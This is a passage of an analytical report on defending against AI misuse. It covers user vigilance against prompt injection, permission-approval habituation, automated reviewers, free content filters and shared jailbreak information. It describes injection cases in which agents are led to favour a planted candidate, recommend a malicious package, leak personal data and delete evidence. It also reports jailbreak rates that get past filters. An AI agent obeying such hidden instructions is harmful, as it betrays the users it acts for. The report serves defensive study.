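Defenders can also make attacks less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses. The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, many written for legitimate security testing, with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. They mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

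This is the best recent evidence that attackers don't need the strongest models for much of what they do. It is also good news for defenders, because changing default passwords makes a company safer from attackers using any model, including those with no safeguards. But the finding covers only attacks that the NCSC knew about, over about three months, and doesn't cover fraud, weapons or attackers who are saving a jailbreak for a better model.

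Good practice also takes money that many organisations haven't spent. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades. Some of the agency's advice costs little to follow, such as limiting how many requests an account can make and slowing down sign-ups from disposable email addresses. The NCSC also recommends planting decoys where no legitimate user would go. These warn the defender early and use up the attacking agent's time and attempts.

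## Whether trust in AI tools makes users less vigilant

The user of an AI tool is often the last person who could stop a prompt injection attack, so users' vigilance affects how many victims the attacker gets. AI tools are right most of the time and come with more safeguards every year, so users may check them less.

### Three explanations for missed errors

The claim that trust makes users less vigilant can refer to three different effects. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking because the system is usually right. Habituation means that people stop paying attention to something they see repeatedly, so a user who has approved 200 harmless requests barely reads the next one. Risk compensation means taking more risks because one feels protected, as some drivers may do when they wear a seat belt.

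A user who approves a dangerous command could be doing any of these. Each would show up in a different experiment and calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Experiment that would show it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Give people the same wrong output from a tool that has been right 99% of the time or 70% of the time, and compare how many catch it | Make output easier to check |
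| Habituation | Put the same dangerous request at a random point in a session, and see whether people miss it more often later on | Send fewer and clearer requests |
| Risk compensation | Give two groups the same tool, tell only one that a safeguard protects it, and compare how carefully they check | Tell users what the safeguard misses |

In a 2022 experiment at Stanford University, Neil Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is consistent with automation bias, but the assistant may also have made bad suggestions that ordinary checking would not have caught.

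Later research on code review is mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a study in which changes co-written by AI were merged faster and drew fewer comments than changes by humans alone. The reviewers may have been careless, or the changes may have been simpler. They also cite eye-tracking research in which developers did not review code labelled as AI-written more thoroughly overall, but looked at it for longer.

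### The "Are You Sure?" experiment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied what people do when an attacker has already turned an AI agent against them. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. About 87% used language models frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or technical jobs. Each participant spent about 40 minutes on three tasks with simulated agents, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. They told participants to concentrate on the tasks and didn't mention that every agent was under attack.

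There were nine attacks, one for each task in the study:

- Five hid instructions in material the agent read. In one, hidden text in a résumé made the agent favour a candidate. In another, a tampered questionnaire made it report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- Three exploited the agent's memory. One agent recommended a malicious software package because of a poisoned guide, one copied a user's health details into a flight booking, and one sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence.
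- One corrupted the description of a travel tool, so that the agent overstated the price of a rival service.

The attacks worked on GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, 98.9% of the time in tests before the experiment. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often attackers can take over an agent, and doing so is much harder with the best current models.

After each task, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, then asked what was wrong and checked whether the answer described the attack. Participants who had seen only a one-time message about possible risks noticed something 8.6% of the time and described the attack correctly 2.7% of the time. These are probably shares of tasks, not people, because 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one attack.

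The participants had expected to notice attacks more often than they did. Before the tasks, 97% said they had at least moderate trust in AI systems, and about 76% said they often or always double-checked the output. Neither their confidence nor how often they said they checked predicted whether they noticed an attack. The rate of noticing was 8.26% among those who said they checked often and 8.22% among the rest. Surveys in which people rate their own vigilance are therefore weak evidence of how vigilant they are.

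Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals did worse than other participants. With only the one-time notice, professionals noticed the attack 6.8% of the time and others 9.6%. On a task where the agent recommended a malicious package, no professional noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Experts may judge the quality of an agent's work and forget to ask whether someone has tampered with it. But the main comparison included only 69 professionals and 114 others, so its gap of under three points could easily be chance, and it is safer to conclude only that technical skill gave no visible protection.

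Participants' trust before the experiment was only weakly linked to whether they noticed attacks. Those who noticed at least one had started with slightly lower trust, 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96. But when the researchers divided participants by starting trust, those with high and low trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate, 8.3% and 8.2%. The difference was larger when trust was measured after each task. Participants with low trust in an agent's output noticed attacks 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those with higher trust. This is weaker evidence that trust makes users less vigilant, because people who had noticed something strange would naturally trust the output less.

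The experiment is good evidence that vigilance is low, but it doesn't test for automation bias, because nobody did the tasks without AI and the researchers didn't vary how reliable the agents had been. People might miss a tampered résumé just as often if a human assistant summarised it.

### Which warnings helped

The researchers assigned each participant one of three kinds of warning: the notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the user when the agent's output looked suspicious. Only 24% of people who got the notice remembered seeing it. Participants noticed attacks 20% of the time with the reminder and 25% with the alert. The share who could also describe the attack seems to have risen to 17.2% with the alert, although the paper labels this figure inconsistently.

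Alerts helped more when the agent's work was easier to check. Noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, where users can quickly compare the output with what they expected. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email, where checking takes longer.

The exact size of these gains is doubtful. The paper describes groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables give 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance, though both probably did better than the notice. The study also had no group without a warning. Every task contained an attack, so participants probably saw few false alarms. In ordinary use, attacks are rare and most alerts would be false, so people would learn to ignore them.

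Unexpectedly, participants who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the attack often came away trusting AI more. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." In the group with alerts, participants who missed the attacks rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed them (3.96). Li and colleagues read the high ratings as a sign that users appreciate a useful interruption, but it seems more likely that users find a session pleasant when they don't notice that anything has gone wrong.

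Warnings raised both detection and trust, but partly in different people. The group with alerts as a whole caught about three times as many attacks as the group with the notice, which counts against the claim that more trust always means less vigilance. The people who missed attacks are still a concern, because their confidence grew after a failure. Over 90% of those who noticed an attack after seeing a reminder or an alert said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers didn't test whether they were.

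### Approving requests by habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether users are vigilant. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to plant dangerous requests and count how many users refuse them.

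Anthropic studied whether users catch dangerous permission requests by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

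This is the most direct evidence of habituation with AI tools, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't report placing the dangerous command at random points, and testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. Tiredness could also explain the fall in the catch rate. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful, while not risking their own code may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated reviewer as a replacement for manual approval. It is plausible that the catch rate is low and falls over a session, but the rate in real work could be quite different.

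People can do much better when requests are few and clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the actions that overreached. They saw only 18 requests, each with a plain description of what would happen and to whom. The comparison with Anthropic's testers is rough, because a lounge pass is much less dangerous than a destructive command, and some participants may have wanted one.

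Users can hardly review a request carefully when it is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information to judge it. Some cases fell into both groups. A request to run a script, for example, may show the script's name but not what it does. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to read than a command, though users may also reject plans because they disagree with them, not because they see a danger.

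Users who tire of approving requests can also turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered questions on permissions. Of these, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The 33.6% figure is probably too low, because people don't always notice when they become less careful.

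### Experienced users who watch instead of approving

Users who stop approving an AI agent's every action can still be vigilant. New Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's study, describes this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

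In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 73.9% said they review its changes by hand. Three quarters said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Someone who skims harmless requests and saves their attention for dangerous ones may catch more problems than someone who tries to read everything.

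Watching an agent works well when it goes wrong slowly and the user can undo the damage. It is a weak defence against prompt injection, because the agent can send a file to an attacker in a single step, before anyone interrupts. Users who interrupt more often aren't necessarily catching more attacks, since they may be correcting the agent's work or changing their minds.

Automated review is the main alternative. In Anthropic's test, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a human had approved, while humans blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier article, which reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The company wrote that switching is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The two articles are compatible, because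 few people seem to review that carefully. Whether someone should hand over approval depends on what share of dangerous commands they catch themselves, which most people don't know.

### Whether feeling protected makes people careless

The case for risk compensation is much weaker. The idea has a long history in road safety and health, where the evidence is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) mentions a 2000 review by Hedlund, who concluded that people compensate in some settings and not in others. According to the review, four factors matter: whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it helps them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have.

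These factors suggest that the effect will vary across AI products. A chatbot user rarely sees a classifier at work and has little reason to act differently because of it. A developer who runs an agent in a sandbox can see the protection, finds approvals tedious and can turn them off at any time, so compensation is more likely.

Experiments in other fields have had mixed results on whether protection makes people less careful. A video from the World Economic Forum's *Risk Compensation* series describes a virtual-reality study in which roofers took 55% more risk when they had full safety equipment. In cybersecurity, *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* reports an online experiment with 4,800 people in four countries. Participants who had bought insurance against cyberattacks kept up their security practices or improved them.

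No published experiment seems to have tested risk compensation with AI safeguards by changing only what users believe about their protection. Some findings come close. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 55.1% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards limited risky actions, and 82.2% said so for an isolated environment. This may be sensible, because the same permission is less dangerous in a sandbox. It becomes a problem only if users' reduced caution adds more risk than the safeguard removes. People who saw warnings and missed the attack also reported more trust, but a questionnaire about trust doesn't measure risky behaviour.

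In Yan's experiment, one group set its own rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who approved every action individually. If habituation were the cause, the group with rules should have approved a smaller share, because it saw only about 11 requests instead of 18. These participants may have felt that their rules already protected them.

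Other explanations are possible. People who chose "never" for an action were not asked about it, so the requests went to the less cautious participants. This can't explain the whole gap, because of all the overreaching actions in the group with rules, counting those the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% went ahead. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment had ended. Participants in all groups reported similar feelings of control, which counts against the idea that people with rules felt safer.

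Even if risk compensation is real, a strong safeguard can leave users safer. Suppose a safeguard blocks 89% of dangerous actions, as the automated reviewer did in Anthropic's test, and the user then stops checking altogether. The user is still safer than before if their own checks had been catching less than 89% of those actions.

| User | Dangerous actions that get through without the safeguard | With the safeguard, if the user stops checking |
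|---|---|---|
| Typical tester, catches 13.6% | 86.4% | 11% |
| Careful user, catches 95% (invented) | 5% | 11% |

The typical tester is far better off because they had little vigilance to lose, but the careful user is worse off. If the safeguard and the user miss dangerous actions independently, the careful user must still catch about 55% of what the safeguard lets through to break even. Risk compensation is therefore mainly a danger for people and organisations that currently check carefully.

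### What vigilance is worth to an attacker

The same arithmetic applies to attackers. If an attacker reaches N users, the AI tool obeys the hidden instructions with probability q, and users catch a share c of the resulting actions, then

successes = N × q × (1 − c)

The table assumes 1,000 targets and a tool that always obeys (q = 1).

| Change in catch rate | Successes before | Successes after | After ÷ before |
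|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 50 | 150 | 3.0 |
| 30% to 10% | 700 | 900 | 1.29 |
| 17% to 5%, as with Anthropic's testers | 830 | 950 | 1.14 |
| 8.6% to 25%, from notice to alert in Li and colleagues | 914 | 750 | 0.82 |

A ten-point fall among careful users triples the number of successful attacks, while a twenty-point fall among careless users increases it by less than a third. The last row gives a favorable estimate for the alert because it assumes that everyone who notices something odd also stops the attack.

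In absolute terms, the number of victims rises more in the careless group, because each percentage point of lost vigilance adds ten victims. Whether the absolute or the relative increase matters more depends on the attacker's costs. Suppose an attack costs $2,000 to prepare and earns $20 per victim (invented figures), so the attacker breaks even at 100 victims. If careful users' vigilance falls from 95% to 85%, a $1,000 loss becomes a $1,000 profit, and an attack that nobody would have tried becomes worthwhile. If careless users' vigilance falls from 30% to 10%, the profit rises from $12,000 to $16,000, but the attack was already worthwhile.

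This also shows why modest gains in vigilance deter few criminals. The alert in the experiment by Li and colleagues would leave an attacker with 82% of the victims. Making the tool harder to fool protects users more. At the 2.0% rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, only 20 of 1,000 tools would obey the attacker. Even if users caught none of these attacks, they would lose less than users who caught 95% of attacks on a tool that always obeyed.

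User vigilance protects least against harms that need only one success. If an attacker targets ten employees through tools that always obey, and any one employee can expose the company's files, the attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding even if each employee catches 95% of attacks. That chance rises to 80% if each catches 85%, and success is practically certain if each catches 30%.

Users who notice an attack can also protect others. Even the 2.7% who could describe what had happened would be 27 people out of 1,000 targets. If one of them reported it quickly, the provider could block the attack for everyone. Such reports help most when the attacker needs days to reach all the targets, and not at all when the attack hits them all at once. At least for slow campaigns, a simple way to report something odd may therefore help more than another warning.

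### Organisations that rely on a supplier's safeguards

Organisations, like people, can become less vigilant, for example by cutting their own checks because their AI supplier has good ones. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for attacks. They rated over-reliance on language models as the most serious of five risks, above invented answers and data leaks. They worried that an analyst who trusts a wrong answer will miss a real attack.

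One manager described how trust in AI tools might make users less vigilant. People find that a model works in everyday life and then that it works for security, so they skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. This combines automation bias with a gradual change of habit. The manager was making a prediction, though a few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

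The interviewees knew which safeguards they wanted, but had put few of them in place. Almost all mentioned systems that let a model look up the organisation's own documents before it answers, which should reduce mistakes, but only one used such a system. Several proposed retraining a model on their own security data, but none had done it. Many recommended running models on the organisation's own computers to protect sensitive data, while 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models at work. One security chief said that employees forwarded company data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

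Misplaced trust in the supplier doesn't explain this gap well. All but one of the interviewees distrusted the companies that provide language models, mostly over data. They gave more practical reasons for not acting on their own advice, including a lack of training data and machine-learning skills, and pressure to keep up with competitors and attackers. Thurner and colleagues worry that this pressure will bring models into security work before adequate safeguards are ready. If so, telling organisations to be more suspicious would help less than giving them safeguards they are able to run.

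The interviewees were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, who described their own practices, so they may have overstated how carefully they check. Nobody measured how many attacks their teams missed with or without AI.

Suppliers also make some of these decisions for their customers. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default in new Claude Code sessions on its plans for individuals and teams, unless the customer had fixed a different setting. Enterprise administrators got more time to review the change. A small firm may therefore have moved from human approval to automated review without anyone choosing it. Given how few dangerous commands the testers caught, the change probably makes most such firms safer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

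Customers who rely on the same supplier's safeguard also share its weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated reviewer by planting synthetic attacks in coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate on ordinary traffic is probably different. But an attacker who finds one of the remaining gaps can use it against every customer with the same default, while human reviewers at different firms would miss different things.

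A firm can test whether its reviewers add anything by copying Anthropic's method of occasionally replacing the text of a request with one that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved. If the reviewers catch 90% of these, the firm has a good reason to keep human approval alongside the supplier's safeguard. If they catch only 10%, they are spending time on approvals that provide little protection, and the firm would do better to limit what the agent can reach.

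## What developers share to prevent misuse

A small firm that can't rely on its users to catch attacks needs other safeguards, but it rarely has the money to build classifiers or employ investigators. Larger developers, non-profits and governments offer tools, information about threats, tests, and the protection that comes with a hosted model. Most of this help is free to obtain, but the firm still has to install it, run it and act on the results.

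### Ready-made filters

The easiest shared tool to use is a ready-made classifier, usually called a filter or a moderation model. OpenAI hosts one that takes text or an image and returns a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on committing crimes. According to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, the service is free for the company's API customers and doesn't count towards their usage limits.

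OpenAI documents several gaps in the filter. It doesn't cover audio, and seven of its categories work only on text, so an image sent alone always scores 0 for harassment or hate, which a careless developer could mistake for a clean result. When a product displays an answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, too late to cut it off partway as Anthropic's output classifier does. The filter also has no category for prompt injection. A hidden instruction to forward a customer's file to a stranger would probably pass because it contains no harassment, violence or criminal advice.

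A hosted filter also lasts only as long as its owner runs it, whereas a firm that has downloaded an open-weight filter can keep running it whatever the maker decides. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has for years offered Perspective API, a free service that rates how abusive an online comment is likely to seem. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what researchers lose, since many of them used the service to measure abusive language and to test language models.

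### Attaching a filter to a product

Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, describes Shieldstral, an open-weight filter that the French company Mistral released in summer 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Each call gives the filter a standing instruction about the context and how strict to be, one yes-or-no question, and the text or image to judge. The filter returns the probability that the answer is yes.

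A hypothetical shop with a customer service chatbot could attach it like this:

1. A customer sends a message. Before the main model receives it, the shop's software sends it to the filter with a question, such as whether the message threatens someone.
2. The software compares the probability with thresholds that the shop has chosen. It might refuse anything above 0.9, send anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a member of staff, and pass the rest to the main model.
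3. The main model writes an answer, and the filter judges the message and the answer together before the customer sees anything.
4. The software records the scores under the customer's account, so that staff can look for repeated attempts.

The shop must also decide what happens when the filter fails to respond. If the software lets unchecked messages through, an attacker could overload the filter to get past it. If it blocks them, any fault that stops the filter responding also shuts down the chatbot.

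The shop can add a rule by writing a new question, without retraining anything. But each rule needs its own call, so applying four rules to both messages and answers takes eight calls per exchange. This is practical because Shieldstral has only 3 billion parameters and runs on one consumer graphics card, or on an ordinary processor if traffic is light.

Shieldstral, a content filter, had an average F1 score of 84.9% on Mistral's text benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful content a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Ponak found that the filter does better with detailed rules than with terse ones. He also warns that such filters can ignore a customer's rule and fall back on what they learned in training. This problem may not show up on a benchmark whose rules happen to match that training. A forum for crime writers that allows gory scenes but bans real threats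 would be more likely to notice it.

OpenAI's open-weight filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons from a written policy before deciding, which helps firms that have to explain their decisions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens and links to ready-made ones on risks to teenagers, which spares small teams some difficult drafting. But the reasoning takes time and computing power. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its internal version reviews, yet safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, but few small firms have that many.

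Free filters miss many jailbreaks. In a test reported in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Meta's open-weight Llama Guard 4 stopped 54.0% of jailbreaks collected from real use, and OpenAI's moderation service stopped 49.2%. If their mistakes were independent, a product that used both would let through about 23% (0.460 × 0.508). The true figure is probably higher, because the filters likely share some weaknesses. Using both would also add false alarms, since OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless requests and Llama Guard 0.1%. The test was meant to promote a competing filter, which stopped 87.5% of the jailbreaks, so the results may be biased in that filter's favor.

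Attackers can also test requests against an open-weight filter in private, as they can with an open-weight model, so a firm that uses such a filter unchanged should expect some attackers to already have a request that gets past it.

### ROOST's tools for accounts and reviews

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit, gives away software that helps people decide what to do about the scores a filter produces. It launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, and its founders include Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord.

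ROOST has two main programs. Osprey, which Discord built and donated, applies rules to a stream of events such as sign-ups and messages. The social network Bluesky uses it. Coop is a review console that queues flagged content for staff, shows them the context and records their decisions.

Osprey is the more useful of the two against AI misuse, because a filter that checks one request at a time can't detect a task split into harmless parts. With Osprey, a firm could write a rule that flags any account with five blocked requests in an hour, or any group of new accounts that share a payment card. Large laboratories have this kind of account monitoring. Osprey gives small developers the software for it, but not analysts who know which rules to write.

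Anyone can download both programs and run them on their own computers. One unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users estimates that Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. That organisation was already spending heavily on these tools, but a firm that had been spending nothing would have new costs for servers, maintenance and reviewers.

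ROOST has chosen not to build new detection models or identity checks, so users of its software have to get those elsewhere. To help, it collects open-weight filters from other developers and holds sessions on how to use them. As of May 2026 it had hired no full-time engineers for its development team, so improvements depended heavily on outside contributors.

### Matching known abuse images

The oldest widely used form of sharing concerns images of child sexual abuse. When investigators identify such an image, they compute a hash, a short string of numbers that works like a fingerprint. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) keep lists of these hashes. A platform checks the hash of each upload against a list, so it doesn't need a copy of the original image.

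Small platforms can take part by using Meta's matching software, which is open source. ROOST took over the support sessions for its new users in June 2025. Coop connects to this software, sends matches to a reviewer and files reports with NCMEC. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material, but in 2024 more than 8% of the technology industry's reports had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence happened or which police force to tell.

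Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, which is a serious gap now that AI can generate new ones. OpenAI therefore also runs a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for new material. Access to these classifiers is more limited. OpenAI offers its own only to approved organisations, and tells developers never to send suspected abuse images to its free moderation service. It is also unclear how well the various tools work, and ROOST began an independent study of their accuracy in November 2026.

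### Reports on banned accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI publish free reports about misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's 2026 report covers the stolen API keys and the attacks on AI companies described earlier, which would help a small firm decide what to protect first. OpenAI also describes new patterns of child abuse involving AI so that other companies can look for them.

These reports are better for planning than for stopping an attack in progress. Anthropic's report covered operations dating back to December 2025, at least eight months before it came out. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they know little about misuse they failed to detect.

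### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest developers share more detailed information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve classifiers or plan tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participating members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

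Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum reports that this led to concrete security improvements but gives no figures. FAR.AI's test in July 2026 suggests that membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for good safeguards. The Forum did not list the maker of Grok 4.5, the easiest model to jailbreak, as a member, but it did list Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second easiest.

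Few smaller developers could join the Frontier Model Forum. For membership, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A small company with an excellent open-weight model might meet that test, because the best open-weight models trail the leaders by less than a year. But according to its *Membership* page, the Forum also asks applicants for evidence that they can develop or deploy such models at scale, a published approach to managing the models' risks, and at least three years of financial support. A firm whose chatbot is built on another company's model has almost no chance of qualifying.

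The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. It also plans to distribute more tools to the wider industry, though some will be too sensitive to publish.

### Why working jailbreaks stay within a small circle

A hash of an abuse image is very useful to a platform but of little use to an offender, who can't easily reconstruct the picture from it. A working jailbreak is equally useful to both sides, because a defender can train a classifier on it and an attacker can use it directly. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this by scoring a public jailbreak as more serious than a confidential one.

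The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each firm that receives a jailbreak has a 2% chance of letting it leak (an invented figure) and the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.98^n

for n firms. With the six members of the Forum, that is about 11%. With 100 firms it is about 87%, which is close to publishing the jailbreak outright.

Publishing a jailbreak does the most harm to the developers who are slowest to block it. Attackers can copy it on the first day, and while a large laboratory might block it within days, a team with two engineers might need weeks. But secrecy also harms small developers. If their product has the same weakness, they don't know they need to fix it, and anyone who finds the jailbreak independently can still exploit it.

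As a compromise, a large developer can retrain an open-weight filter on confidential jailbreaks and release the new version, which protects the filter's users without giving attackers a list of prompts. Developers can also publish attack methods without the finished attacks. A method remains useful for testing after developers have patched the original prompt.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI took roughly this approach with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard in July 2026. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found combination of the listed jailbreak techniques from reliably getting usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already run in their products, so a company that fails can't argue that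 the technology doesn't exist.

The standard is free to read, and a developer could run a similar test itself for a few thousand dollars, not counting the work of building the attack software. FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of its tests and gave complete transcripts of successful jailbreaks only to the affected companies.

Timm and colleagues recommend five improvements. The table shows which of these each kind of smaller developer can make itself and which depend on its model supplier, judged by how much of the system the developer controls.

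| Improvement | Small model maker | Team adapting an open-weight model | Firm using a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model's reasoning | Yes | Yes, if the model writes it out | Only if the supplier reveals it |
| Monitor the model's internal signals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add separate filters for requests and answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train the model to rank developers' instructions above users' | Yes | Yes, with further training | No |
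| Test against combined jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the supplier permits it |

A failed test is more informative than a passed one because it reveals a weakness that other companies have already fixed. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker, as GPT-5.5 was to AISI's red team.

The standard also leaves out the misuse that many smaller developers are most likely to face. It doesn't cover fraud, and FAR.AI tested models only through direct chat requests, without tools or outside documents, so the results don't measure resistance to prompt injection. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would be a reasonable minimum for weapons and hacking, but a public body buying a customer service chatbot would need other tests too.

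### Public guidance and bounties

AISI also publishes material that any developer can use. Under its 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, sets out a plan, collects evidence, arranges further checks after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough. AISI's free, open-source program Inspect runs tests on AI models and records the results. Neither gives a small developer access to AISI's red team or private attack tools, and following the guidance takes staff time to collect the evidence.

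GovAI published a free survey of safeguards against extreme misuse in August 2026. Two of the five practices it covers change the model itself, through the choice of training data and through later training. Firms that use hosted models have to leave those two practices to their supplier, but they can still monitor use, control access and test before release.

Bounty programmes share less than the other schemes because the findings go to the company that runs the programme. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. Firms that build on Fable benefit when Anthropic fixes a reported weakness, but a competitor whose model has the same weakness may never hear about it.

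### Protection from a hosted model's supplier

The most valuable help for a firm that builds on a hosted model is the supplier's safeguards, which the supplier can update without any work by the firm. FAR.AI tested models through the same kind of API that such firms use, so its results are a fair guide to the safeguards they get. By that measure, a firm that built on Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 got far stronger safeguards than one that built on Grok 4.5. Choosing a different supplier may therefore do more against these harms than any filter the firm could add.

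The supplier's restrictions also apply to the firm. Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing, for example, which could stop a security testing company's product from working. Some suppliers make exceptions. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences.

A model supplier sees all the traffic from a firm's product as coming from a single customer, so one malicious user could get the whole product blocked. OpenAI lets firms attach a safety identifier, a code for the individual user, to each request. If someone then makes dangerous requests, OpenAI can block that person without blocking everyone else. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, so this protection depends on the firm's cooperation.

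A firm that builds on another company's model has to handle the remaining safeguards itself. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to moderate content, keep humans involved and test their applications by attacking them. OpenAI can return moderation scores with each answer, but the model still answers normally, so the firm's software has to control whether users see the result.

A supplier also can't know which users are allowed to see which data. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot for someone else's order history, the supplier's classifiers may not flag the request. The shop has to write its software so that the chatbot can retrieve only the logged-in customer's records, whatever query the model generates. If the chatbot can issue refunds, the shop also has to require staff approval above a set amount. These controls work whether a customer makes the request directly or an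 attacker hides instructions in an email, and they still work when a jailbreak gets past the other safeguards.

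## Whether shared prevention works for smaller developers

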